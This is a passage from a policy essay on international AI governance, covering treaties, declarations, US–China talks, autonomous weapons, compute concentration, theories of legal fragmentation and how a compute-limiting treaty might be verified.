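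Enforcement of the convention is mild. Each party must have an independent domestic oversight body and report to a conference of all the parties within two years, then periodically. The convention has no court of its own. A German could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights about a government's use of AI, but would have to rely on the older European Convention on Human Rights.

The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council members, and it had not taken effect by the end of 2025. The United States signed it under the Biden administration but looks unlikely to ratify it, since the Trump administration told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI.

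### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has the widest membership but has not tried to write binding rules on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies by consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments, companies and others. The resolution limits both to non-military AI.

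The consensus ended in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel still published its first report in time for the first Global Dialogue, for which the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva in July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The Dialogue's output is a summary by its co-chairs, which no state has to follow.

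The panel might still matter if governments accept its findings as a common starting point, as climate negotiators do with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC began work in 1988, four years before states adopted the UN climate convention.

### The OECD, the G7 and the summits

The OECD's AI principles are the oldest of these agreements and may have had the most influence on law. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted them in 2019 and updated them in 2024. They are a recommendation, so they do not legally bind members. Non-members including Brazil, Argentina and Saudi Arabia have also adopted them, and the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them in 2019. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention define an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD. This is some evidence that international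 law on AI is not simply fragmenting, although countries can agree on a definition more easily than on duties.

The G7's Hiroshima Process, begun under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Since 2025, the OECD has collected companies' reports on how they apply the code, but companies that break it face only embarrassment. At the G7's 2026 summit in Évian, the heads of frontier AI companies sat at the leaders' table, according to Brookings.

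A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China was among about 60 countries that endorsed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

The newest text in this tradition is the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the leaders of nine states signed it (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom), along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign.

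The declaration is unusually specific for a political text. The signatories promise to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in a standard format. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". That covers the stage at which lawyers doubt whether the EU's AI Act applies to the OpenAI and Anthropic hacking incidents. But nobody can sue to enforce the promise, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a joint mechanism for reporting incidents would help.

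### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most compute, have held occasional talks about AI since 2023. President Biden and President Xi recognised the need for official talks that November, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by Sandia National Laboratories, describes the results as modest. One reason was that the delegations were badly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

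Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation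 and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the new US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

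A promise that only one side has described in public is hard to rely on. The omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong, since governments often publicise different parts of a meeting. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by the end of November how the promise would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target, or approves a list of hundreds in a few minutes. The presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

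### Who is bound, and what is left out

| Arrangement | Legally binding? | United States | China | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | No | Yes | No | Covers technology with military uses |
| WAICO | Yes, once its founding treaty is in force | No | Yes | Not among its announced aims |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | Signed in 2024 | No | Excluded |
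| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No | UN member, but opposed the panel's appointment | Yes | Excluded |
| OECD AI Principles | No | Yes | Only the G20 version | No specific rules |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | No | Yes | No | No specific rules |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | No | Yes | Yes | No specific rules |
| Paris Declaration (2026) | No | No | No | No specific rules |
| US–China dialogue | No | Yes | Yes | Included, by the American account |

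The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence. Parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. Governments insisted on such exclusions partly because they did not want human rights bodies examining weapons and intelligence programmes. The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion. The most developed AI rules therefore leave out military use, even though it is the main justification for the US chip controls.

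The law of armed conflict applies to military AI as it does to any other weapon. It requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to call off attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. But there is no binding rule on how much control a human must have over an AI system that selects or attacks targets. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present endorsed the voluntary final document, and the United States and China were not among them.

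### Autonomous weapons

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts began formal meetings in 2017 and agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. Its latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible instrument and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The mandate left open whether the instrument should be binding.

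Most of the states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons favour a two-tier approach. The treaty would ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict or that no human can adequately control, and regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they may operate. Russia, India and the United States have resisted new binding rules. China has supported a ban in principle but proposed a very narrow definition that covers only weapons nobody can switch off once they start. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict them.

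The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. The General Assembly can act by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations in New York. A majority could also start treaty negotiations through the Assembly, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. A ban without the leading military powers would probably still influence opinion and some arms buyers, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons. Even if states agreed to negotiate now, a treaty would take years to enter into force.

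### How much compute each arrangement covers

Epoch AI's shares by location (72 per cent in the United States, 10 in China and 18 elsewhere) give a range for each arrangement. If the US is a member, the minimum share of world compute in member states is 72 per cent, and if China is a member, add 10. Other members count as zero for the minimum. For the maximum, assume that they have the whole 18 per cent:

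| Arrangement | Minimum (per cent) | Maximum (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue, Bletchley Declaration | 72 + 10 = 82 | 100 |
| US–China dialogue | 82 | 82 |
| Pax Silica, OECD, G7 | 72 | 90 |
| Council of Europe convention, if the US ratifies | 72 | 90 |
| WAICO | 10 | 28 |
| Council of Europe convention, if the US does not ratify | 0 | 18 |
| Paris Declaration, states only | 0 | 18 |

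WAICO's maximum is much too high because it includes every chip outside the United States and China, as if they were all in the other 28 founding states. Its true share is probably only a little above China's.

The Council of Europe's convention is a binding treaty with real duties, but without the United States it would include neither of the two large holders of AI compute, and its parties would host less than a fifth of the world's total. WAICO includes China, the other large holder, but its treaty seems to regulate very little. The arrangements that include both countries create no legal obligations.

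These shares matter less for the Council of Europe's convention, which is mostly about how governments use AI, than they would for a treaty that limited the training of large models. A party to the convention can stop its police from using a biased system even if the servers are in Virginia. A treaty limiting training would be much weaker without the countries where most of that training happens.

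Counting only states also understates how much compute the Paris Declaration covers, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed it too. Epoch AI estimated that the two companies together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. They may therefore bring more compute to the declaration than all nine governments, though the two shares can overlap because the companies' compute is counted by user and the governments' by location. Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI did not sign.

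### States in more than one group

Many states belong to several arrangements:

| State | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO | Signed Council of Europe convention | Paris Declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | Yes | Not among the first ten | No | Through the EU | Yes |
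| Canada | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brazil | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO in July. It apparently saw no need to choose between Washington and Beijing, and neither made it choose. Brazil belongs to WAICO and follows the OECD's principles, but it has not joined Pax Silica.

A state's position in the supply chain explains some of the membership. Pax Silica's members include makers of chips and memory, producers of minerals, and Gulf states with money and energy to invest. Most of WAICO's founders have little compute. Politics also explains much of the membership. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela had reasons to join a Chinese organisation long before AI chips became scarce. Bean notes that critics have faulted Pax Silica for leaving out Canada, a rich American ally with minerals and a well-known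 AI company. The November 2026 chip rule treats Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil alike, yet Singapore is in Pax Silica, while Indonesia and Brazil are in WAICO.

### Overlap and real conflict

Kazakhstan's two memberships do not conflict, because Pax Silica creates no obligations. The Netherlands can likewise promise secure supply chains in one declaration and open evaluation results in another without conflict.

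The Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act are both binding, and they overlap. The convention therefore lets EU members apply EU rules among themselves on the subjects it covers, as long as they respect the convention's purpose. The International Law Commission recommended this kind of clause, which should prevent most conflicts between the two.

A conflict could arise later if WAICO adopted a binding programme requiring members to open their national supercomputers to one another's companies. Kazakhstan's supercomputer depends on American chips. If Kazakhstan gave Chinese developers more than about 760 H100s' worth of capacity, the operator would risk losing future supplies from the United States. If Kazakhstan refused them that capacity, it would break its WAICO duty. The Vienna Convention's rules on successive treaties would not resolve this conflict, because it would be between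 a treaty and American domestic law.

The Pax Silica Declaration says members will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. If the United States did this by making export licences easier for members to get, it would invite another most-favoured-nation complaint at the WTO, and it could not use a political declaration as a defence against a treaty claim.

### Are the groupings separate legal orders?

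The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a developed legal system needs both rules of conduct and rules for identifying which norms count as law, changing them, and deciding disputes about them. The EU has all of these. Its institutions adopt regulations, and its highest court interprets them.

Pax Silica has no binding rules. WAICO has a treaty and a headquarters, but its members have not yet used them to make AI law. The Council of Europe's convention imposes duties and has a conference that can consider amendments, but it has no court, and it belongs to an older human rights system that its drafters did not want to leave. So far, governments have created rival AI institutions and some common texts with very little substance. Political scientists would call this fragmentation, but it involves few of the conflicting obligations that worried the International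 Law Commission.

States can divide a market without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom, 1949–1994). CoCom had no founding treaty and its decisions were not legally binding, but its members agreed on common lists of restricted goods and wrote them into national laws that exporters had to obey. If Pax Silica's security working group agreed on a similar list and members adopted it in the same way, a Dutch or Japanese company could face the bloc's rules in its own country's courts without any binding agreement between the governments.

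## Do powerful states gain from fragmented law?

Governments have created many AI institutions but very few binding AI rules, possibly because this suits the most powerful among them. The best-known general argument of this kind, Benvenisti and Downs's *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), predates the current AI industry. It argues that fragmentation is partly accidental, but that powerful states, above all the United States, also promote it deliberately because it preserves their dominance at a time when open hierarchy looks illegitimate. The paper treats fragmentation as a question of bargaining power, whereas the International Law Commission had treated it mainly as a technical problem for lawyers to manage.

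### How fragmentation could help the strong

Weaker states are numerous and want different things, so they rarely agree on any single issue. In a national parliament, weak groups can overcome this by trading votes, which political scientists call logrolling. Logrolling requires a forum where the same members decide many issues, and international law has few of these. Suppose Chile mainly wants foreign companies to process its lithium locally, and Kenya mainly wants access to rented compute. If one negotiation covered both subjects, each could refuse to sign until the other was satisfied. If different groups of states negotiated the two subjects in different years, Chile and Kenya would have little to offer each other.

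Fragmentation also makes the law hard to reunify. In their long dispute over genetically modified food, for example, the United States relied on WTO rules, which require scientific proof of harm, while the EU relied on the Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty that allows precaution. In 2006 a WTO panel declined to take the protocol into account because some WTO members had not joined it. When institutions overlap like this, powerful states can also threaten to move to a different one if they don't get their way, a threat weaker states can rarely make.

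Finally, a system built piece by piece doesn't look as if anyone designed it, so powerful states can avoid blame for its failings. For chips, this is the weakest part of the argument, because everybody knows which government wrote the controls. It applies better to the absence of global AI rules, for which every government can blame the others.

Benvenisti and Downs identify four strategies that produce these effects. Powerful states prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones. They negotiate at one-off or infrequent meetings. They avoid creating courts and secretariats with independent power, or they limit that power. When a forum becomes too responsive to weaker states, they move to another or create a new one.

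Some of the evidence comes from the early United Nations, whose Charter required specialised agencies, such as the International Monetary Fund, to coordinate with it through its Economic and Social Council. The great powers did nothing to support this coordination and let the overlap grow. Benvenisti later called fragmentation a "divide and conquer" strategy in an essay on two large trade negotiations, one transatlantic and one transpacific.

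### A bargain over chips

A simple example shows how much a buyer can lose by negotiating alone. A supplier has one batch of chips, and selling it to a particular country would create a benefit of 10 for the two sides together. The benefit includes money and anything else they value, such as a promise to admit inspectors. Each side also has an outside option, which is what it would get without the deal. Assume that each side keeps the value of its outside option and that they split the rest equally:

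share = own outside option + ½ × (10 − both outside options)

A lone buyer with no other source of chips gets 0 if there is no deal. If the batch is worth 10 to the buyer and the supplier could resell it elsewhere for 8, the two sides have only 2 left to split. If they split it equally, the supplier gets 9 and the buyer gets 1.

Now suppose the buyers jointly insist on the same terms. The supplier can no longer play them off against each other, and the resale value falls to 2. That leaves 8 to split, so the supplier gets 6 and the buyer gets 4.

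The result changes again if a rival supplier offers the lone buyer terms worth 3. The outside options then add up to 8 + 3 = 11, which is more than the deal is worth, so the two sides make no deal. The supplier resells its chips for 8, and the buyer goes to the rival.

| Situation | Supplier's outside option | Buyer's outside option | Supplier gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone buyer | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
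| Buyers act together | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Lone buyer with a rival offer | 8 | 3 | 8, by reselling | 3, from the rival |
| Buyers act together and have a rival offer | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The example assumes that both sides know all these numbers and negotiate equally well, and that nobody breaks a deal. It also assumes that the buyers stay together, although the supplier could tempt one away with slightly better terms. The most important assumption is that chips are scarce. If the supplier had enough for everyone, it could sell to the other buyers without giving up this deal. Its outside option would then be 0, and even a lone buyer would get 5. Much of a chip supplier's advantage may therefore come from the shortage, which new factories will eventually ease, whatever happens to the law.

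In *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, the economists Spier and Che (2008) modelled a similar pattern in lawsuits, with one defendant facing many plaintiffs who each have fixed costs of going to court. In the model, the defendant divides the plaintiffs and settles with them for less than their claims are jointly worth. The problem gets worse as the number of plaintiffs grows.

In the chip example, law affects the outside options. A treaty in which buyers agreed on common terms would lower the supplier's resale value, while separate deals keep it high. This logic fits Washington's switch to individual deals from the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave most countries the same default allocation. But fragmentation can also give buyers a second supplier. Powerful states gain when their customers are divided but lose when they have to compete with each other for those customers. Benvenisti and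 Downs focus mainly on division among weaker states, so US-China rivalry complicates their argument.

### The four strategies since 2025

**Narrow agreements.** The United States has negotiated over chips one country at a time, as Benvenisti and Downs would expect. Pax Silica is harder to fit into their account because it covers everything from minerals to data centres. In principle, Kazakhstan could use it to offer minerals in return for chips. But BIS still decides on chip licences, so members can't agree among themselves on access to chips, which is what many of them want most. China's WAICO is also broad, but China likewise keeps rare earths, its strongest source of leverage, out of it. The Ministry of Commerce issues rare-earth licences, and Beijing bargains over them directly with Washington.

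**One-off settings.** The United States has relied on summits and declarations, including an AI Opportunity Statement that 35 countries signed in June 2026. Pax Silica has no secretariat, although its proposed working groups could make it more permanent. China has instead given WAICO a headquarters, and it also uses older standing groups. A Chinese official quoted by China Daily mentioned the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a security and economic group, and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces an SCO leaders' declaration on AI in the name of nine member states, which do not include India, a member of both the SCO and Pax Silica.

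American conduct best fits the claim that powerful states prefer weak international bodies. Pax Silica creates no obligations, the United States voted against the membership of the UN's scientific panel, and it still keeps the WTO's Appellate Body empty.

China's choice of a treaty organisation may be a weaker counterexample than it looks, because such an organisation can have little independent power. China's legislature has already ratified the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post about a Foreign Ministry briefing. The ministry described WAICO's work as practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South, which gives it no authority over Chinese companies or exports. The voting rules will matter more than the legal form. If a majority of the 38 founding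 members could bind the rest, China could be outvoted. If decisions need consensus, or China pays most of the budget, the staff in Shanghai are unlikely to do much that Beijing opposes.

China may have chosen a treaty because it is competing for members. President Xi presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Small states have some reason to trust an organisation with a legal basis more than a declaration that the next American president could ignore.

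The United States rejected the statement from the 2025 Paris AI summit and is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of December 2026. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but the US government's stated reasons for leaving had little to do with AI.

The State Department has also tried to stop other countries from switching. Its draft letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement warns them against "duplicative initiatives" and adds that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft names neither China nor WAICO, and the department had not sent it by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). But Reuters, which saw the draft and spoke to a US official, reported that countries joining the Chinese group would lose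 their place in the American one, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Drafts Ultimatum for Allies Joining China's AI Bloc* (2026).

The bargaining example better explains why the United States drafted such a letter, which it would have had no reason to do if overlapping institutions simply helped it. A buyer that expects to be punished for dealing with the rival will value the rival's offer less. If the threat cuts that value from 3 to 1, the outside options add up to 9, the original deal goes ahead, and the supplier gets 8.5.

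China is a less convincing case of switching. It has stayed in the UN's AI bodies, and it proposed WAICO in July 2025, a month before the General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue, so WAICO can't have been a response to losing there. The UN Secretary-General called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, does describe WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system, and it gives China another forum to use if it loses at the UN later.

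### Hegemonic stability theory

The main opposing theory is that a dominant state is the most likely to supply common rules. It grew out of *The World in Depression* (1973), in which the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because no country stabilised the world economy. Britain was no longer able to keep its markets open and lend in a crisis, and the United States was able to but unwilling. Later scholars developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open, rule-based order depends on a dominant state, or hegemon, willing to bear the burden of maintaining it.

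Suppose a worldwide system for reporting AI incidents would cost 50 and bring benefits of 100, which countries receive in proportion to the compute on their territory. The United States, with 72 per cent, would gain 72, so it would benefit even if it paid the whole cost. If ten countries had 10 per cent each, none would pay 50 to gain 10, although together they would be better off with the system. On this view, concentrated compute should lead to more shared rules.

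London (2008) and two co-authors built a formal model of states contributing to a shared benefit, in which the size of the leading state affects who joins. A large leading state forms a narrow coalition of members that contribute a lot, and it builds institutions. A smaller leading state forms a broader coalition. The model fits the sizes of the AI coalitions fairly well, since Pax Silica had 25 signatories in August 2026 and WAICO had 38 members. It doesn't fit their institutions, because Pax Silica's leader has more compute but has built almost none, while WAICO's leader has created a treaty organisation.

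Hegemonic stability theory is better at explaining why a dominant state could supply common rules than when it will. In Kindleberger's own example, the United States was able to lead but chose not to. Today, the United States may also care more about staying ahead of China than about its total gain, in which case a system that helped both countries equally would be worth much less to it than 72. In *When the WTO Works, and How It Fails*, Bradford compares the WTO's successful agreement on intellectual property with its failed talks on competition law, and concludes that cooperation is likely when powerful states' interests align and concentrated interest groups at home support it.

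The intellectual property agreement is also the best reply to hegemonic stability theory. It binds rich and poor members alike, and drug companies in rich countries pushed hard for it. A powerful state can therefore entrench its interests just as well in a single treaty as in many separate ones. Benvenisti and Downs could accept that hegemons supply rules and still object that only the hegemons can change them.

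### Moving an issue to a friendlier forum

Weaker states can also use overlapping institutions. *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Meunier, 2009) distinguishes several tactics that such a regime complex makes possible. In forum-shopping, a state picks the institution most likely to give it a favourable decision on a particular problem. In regime-shifting, it takes an issue to another institution to change the wider rules. In strategic inconsistency, it creates a contradictory rule elsewhere so that it can choose which rule to follow. Across subjects such as trade, refugees and elections, the paper found that complexity sometimes helped powerful states and sometimes helped weaker ones.

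Drug patents are the best example of a success for weaker states. Developing countries had done badly in the WTO's intellectual property talks, so they took the issue to other bodies, including the World Health Organization, where public health had priority. They then cited those bodies' statements in the WTO. In November 2001 all WTO members accepted the Doha Declaration, which confirmed that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. The United States and the EU had wanted something narrower. In 2005 members agreed to write part of the result into the WTO's intellectual property treaty.

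Drezner (2007), in *Regime Proliferation and World Politics*, chose Doha as a hard case for the argument that more institutions give strong states more power. He argues that the United States badly wanted to start a new round of trade talks after the September 11 attacks, which made it unusually hard to walk away. That didn't last, and in the following years Washington put stricter patent rules into trade deals with individual countries.

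Powerful states are generally better placed to gain from fragmented law. They can create new forums, afford the lawyers to work in all of them, and punish states that ignore a decision. Drezner gives the example of Antigua and Barbuda, which won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling but was too small for its trade sanctions to hurt the United States.

Doha may also be hard to repeat for chips because no change in the law would enable Kenya to make a B200. Factories in India could make cheap copies of many drugs once patent law allowed it. A group of states could still get WAICO or a UN body to declare that export controls should not keep AI chips from public hospitals, and the declaration might be useful in a later WTO dispute.

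Defenders of regime complexes can reply that the alternative to several institutions may be a single one that powerful states control, such as the Security Council with its five vetoes, or none at all. It is rarely a single fair one. Drezner also considered a more hopeful possibility in Cato Unbound's *Thickening Global Government* (2007), that organisations perform better when they have to compete for members. There is a little evidence of this in AI. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and it would have less reason to be generous if nobody else were recruiting them. This seems right to me, but such offers help with skills much more than with hardware.

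### Deliberate strategy or by-product

Powerful states could benefit from fragmentation without having caused it. Peters (2017), in *The refinement of international law*, associates it with the rapid growth of specialised fields after 1989 and the rise of new actors, such as international organisations. *Multilateralism's Life Cycle* (2018) argues that the post-war system's success and a wider spread of power have made states less interested in large common treaties. Patrick (2021), in *New Multilateralism*, sees small informal coalitions as a response to formal organisations that failed to adapt. Benvenisti and Downs partly agree, calling the narrow design of the institutions founded around the Second World War mostly "an accident of history".

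Officials' statements are the most direct evidence of intention. Drezner quotes Richard Haass, a senior State Department official under President George W. Bush, who described the administration's approach as "a la carte multilateralism". The political scientist Francis Fukuyama openly recommended overlapping institutions because they would let the United States "forum shop". Both remarks are about twenty years old, and neither concerns AI. The draft letter to the 35 countries is more recent. It shows a wish to keep partners away from a rival group, but it doesn't show that Washington wants those partners divided among themselves.

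Waiting for a confession has an obvious problem. Benvenisti and Downs think fragmentation hides the intentions behind it, so their supporters can treat missing evidence as a sign that the strategy worked. Better tests look at behaviour:

- **Timing.** A state that fragments the law on purpose should change forums soon after weaker states start winning. If fragmentation is a by-product, new forums should follow new technical problems.
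- **Cheap coordination.** A state that merely wants specialised institutions has little reason to refuse shared definitions, or a clause stating which treaty takes priority. A state that wants the law to stay in pieces does.
- **Comparison between subjects.** Deliberate fragmentation should be worst where a coalition of weaker states could cost the powerful most. If it is just as common in subjects such as aviation safety, where nearly everyone wants the same thing, specialisation is the likelier cause.

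The present evidence is mixed. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both borrowed the OECD's definition of AI, which was coordination that took little effort and that the United States did not block. American opposition to the UN panel and the WTO's Appellate Body looks much more like deliberate fragmentation, although it could come from a general dislike of international bodies that has little to do with weaker states' bargaining power.

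A better test would be for Pax Silica's members to ask the United States to publish the same licence terms for all of them, or for WAICO's members to ask China for equal access to its rare earths. Either request would let buyers act together. A refusal would not be conclusive, since both governments could cite security, but that excuse would be less convincing for members that already receive the same chips or metals on separately negotiated terms.

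## Could concentration make a binding AI agreement easier?

Concentrated compute lets a few states dictate terms to others, but those states could also agree on rules covering most of the world's AI hardware. This idea builds on Sastry and colleagues' 2024 argument for regulating AI through compute, which is easy to detect, count and withhold. Governments could use it to see who is training large models, steer resources towards beneficial projects, and enforce bans on dangerous ones. Negotiators of a compute agreement would also only have to agree on a quantity of computing, rather than define a dangerous model.

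Large sites are the easiest to detect. At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute at the end of 2025, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 110 megawatts, enough for almost 90,000 average American homes. A site with 1,000 needs about one megawatt and would fit in an ordinary industrial building. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from any controls, partly to protect privacy.

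### Five governments

Taiwan, South Korea and the United States fabricate about 99 per cent of leading-edge AI chips. Their governments and that of the Netherlands, the only source of EUV machines, could together track or restrict nearly all new AI chips outside China. Rules for new chips would soon cover most of the world's compute, because the stock of chips is growing so fast. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia alone will produce more computing capacity in 2026 than all manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

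Limiting what people do with the chips also requires the consent of the states that host them. The United States and China together host about 82 per cent of AI compute, so China would have to be the fifth government. The United States is unlikely to accept limits that don't apply to its main rival.

Taiwan's status is a serious complication, since Beijing would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state. The nuclear system offers a possible solution. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects Taiwan's reactors under an agreement that also includes the United States, although Taiwan belongs to neither the agency nor the UN.

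### A possible treaty, step by step

Suppose the five governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^27 operations until international experts have reviewed its safety. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.26 × 10^22 operations in a year. Reaching the limit within a year therefore takes

10^27 ÷ (1.26 × 10^22) ≈ 79,000 chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, could only just do it. Developers can link several sites, so the treaty would also have to cover smaller sites, perhaps those with 10,000 chips or more.

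*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 technical mechanisms by how ready they are. By its ratings, governments could start on every step of such a treaty but could not complete any of them:

| Step | Possible now or soon | Still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A legal limit, with totals that developers report | Secure counters on the chips |
| Declarations | Billing records, power data, checks on customers' identity | Proof that a declaration is true without exposing the model |
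| Register | Serial numbers, customs data, location checks by software | Location checks that resist tampering |
| Inspection | Visits to data centres and chip factories | Reliable records of what the chips computed |
| Response to breach | Refusing chips, equipment or cloud access | Switching chips off remotely |

Several domestic laws already use compute thresholds, but they rely on developers to report their own totals. Nvidia's H100 chips have counters that record how many operations they perform, but Nvidia built these for debugging, and a chip's owner may be able to interfere with them. A counter secure enough for a treaty might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common in data centres.

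Cloud companies know who rents their chips and for how long because they bill for the use. Software can also recognise AI training from its use of power, memory and networks. In tests where nobody was trying to hide anything, it was right 95 per cent of the time. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms if training were rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large workloads are AI training and the software misjudges 5 per cent of each kind. It would flag 19 training runs and 49 other workloads, so only 19 of its 68 alarms would be correct. Declarations of what each workload is for would let inspectors concentrate on the alarms that nobody had explained.

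A register would follow each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. Inspectors could sometimes check a chip's location remotely, by having a trusted server send it a coded message that only that chip can answer and time the reply. Signals travel at most about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply to a server there in less than 30 milliseconds. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years.

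The Chip Security Act, a bill that US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, would require such security features on exported AI chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, questions whether these features would damage global trust in American technology. The features also wouldn't show who was using a chip or why. Verifying this inside China is "structurally very difficult", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

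**Inspection.** Inspectors need no new technology to count a data centre's chips and compare them with the register. It is much harder to find out what the chips have computed, because developers will not hand over their models. One proposal is for chips to save a coded fingerprint of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would then choose some chips at random and repeat short parts of the declared training on a computer that both sides trust, to see whether the fingerprints match. If 1 per cent of the chips had taken part in secret training, the chance of a random sample of 300 including at least one of them would be

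1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

A sample this small is enough even for a very large data centre, but it would miss chips that were never registered. Researchers have not yet shown that the fingerprints are secure against a determined cheat. The chips do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. A state with a good laboratory could alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would probably cost too much.

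If a country broke the agreement, the others could refuse to supply it with new chips. This would be a severe penalty for Brazil or the United Arab Emirates. It would add much less pressure on China, which already faces export controls, and would hardly be a credible threat against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. If China or the United States broke the agreement, the most likely penalty would be that the other stopped complying. Chips that needed regular permission from several governments to keep working would allow a stronger response, but the technology is speculative, and few governments would want foreigners to be able to switch off their hospitals' computers.

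Secure counters would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034 if work had begun in April 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that chipmaking could become too dispersed for such controls sometime between about 2032 and 2036. Evidence on China's chips suggests the later date is more likely. Feith (2026) told a US Senate committee that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027. An agreement signed soon would still have to rely mainly on registers and visits, which could probably reveal a huge undeclared data centre but not whether a declared one had exceeded the limit by 50%.

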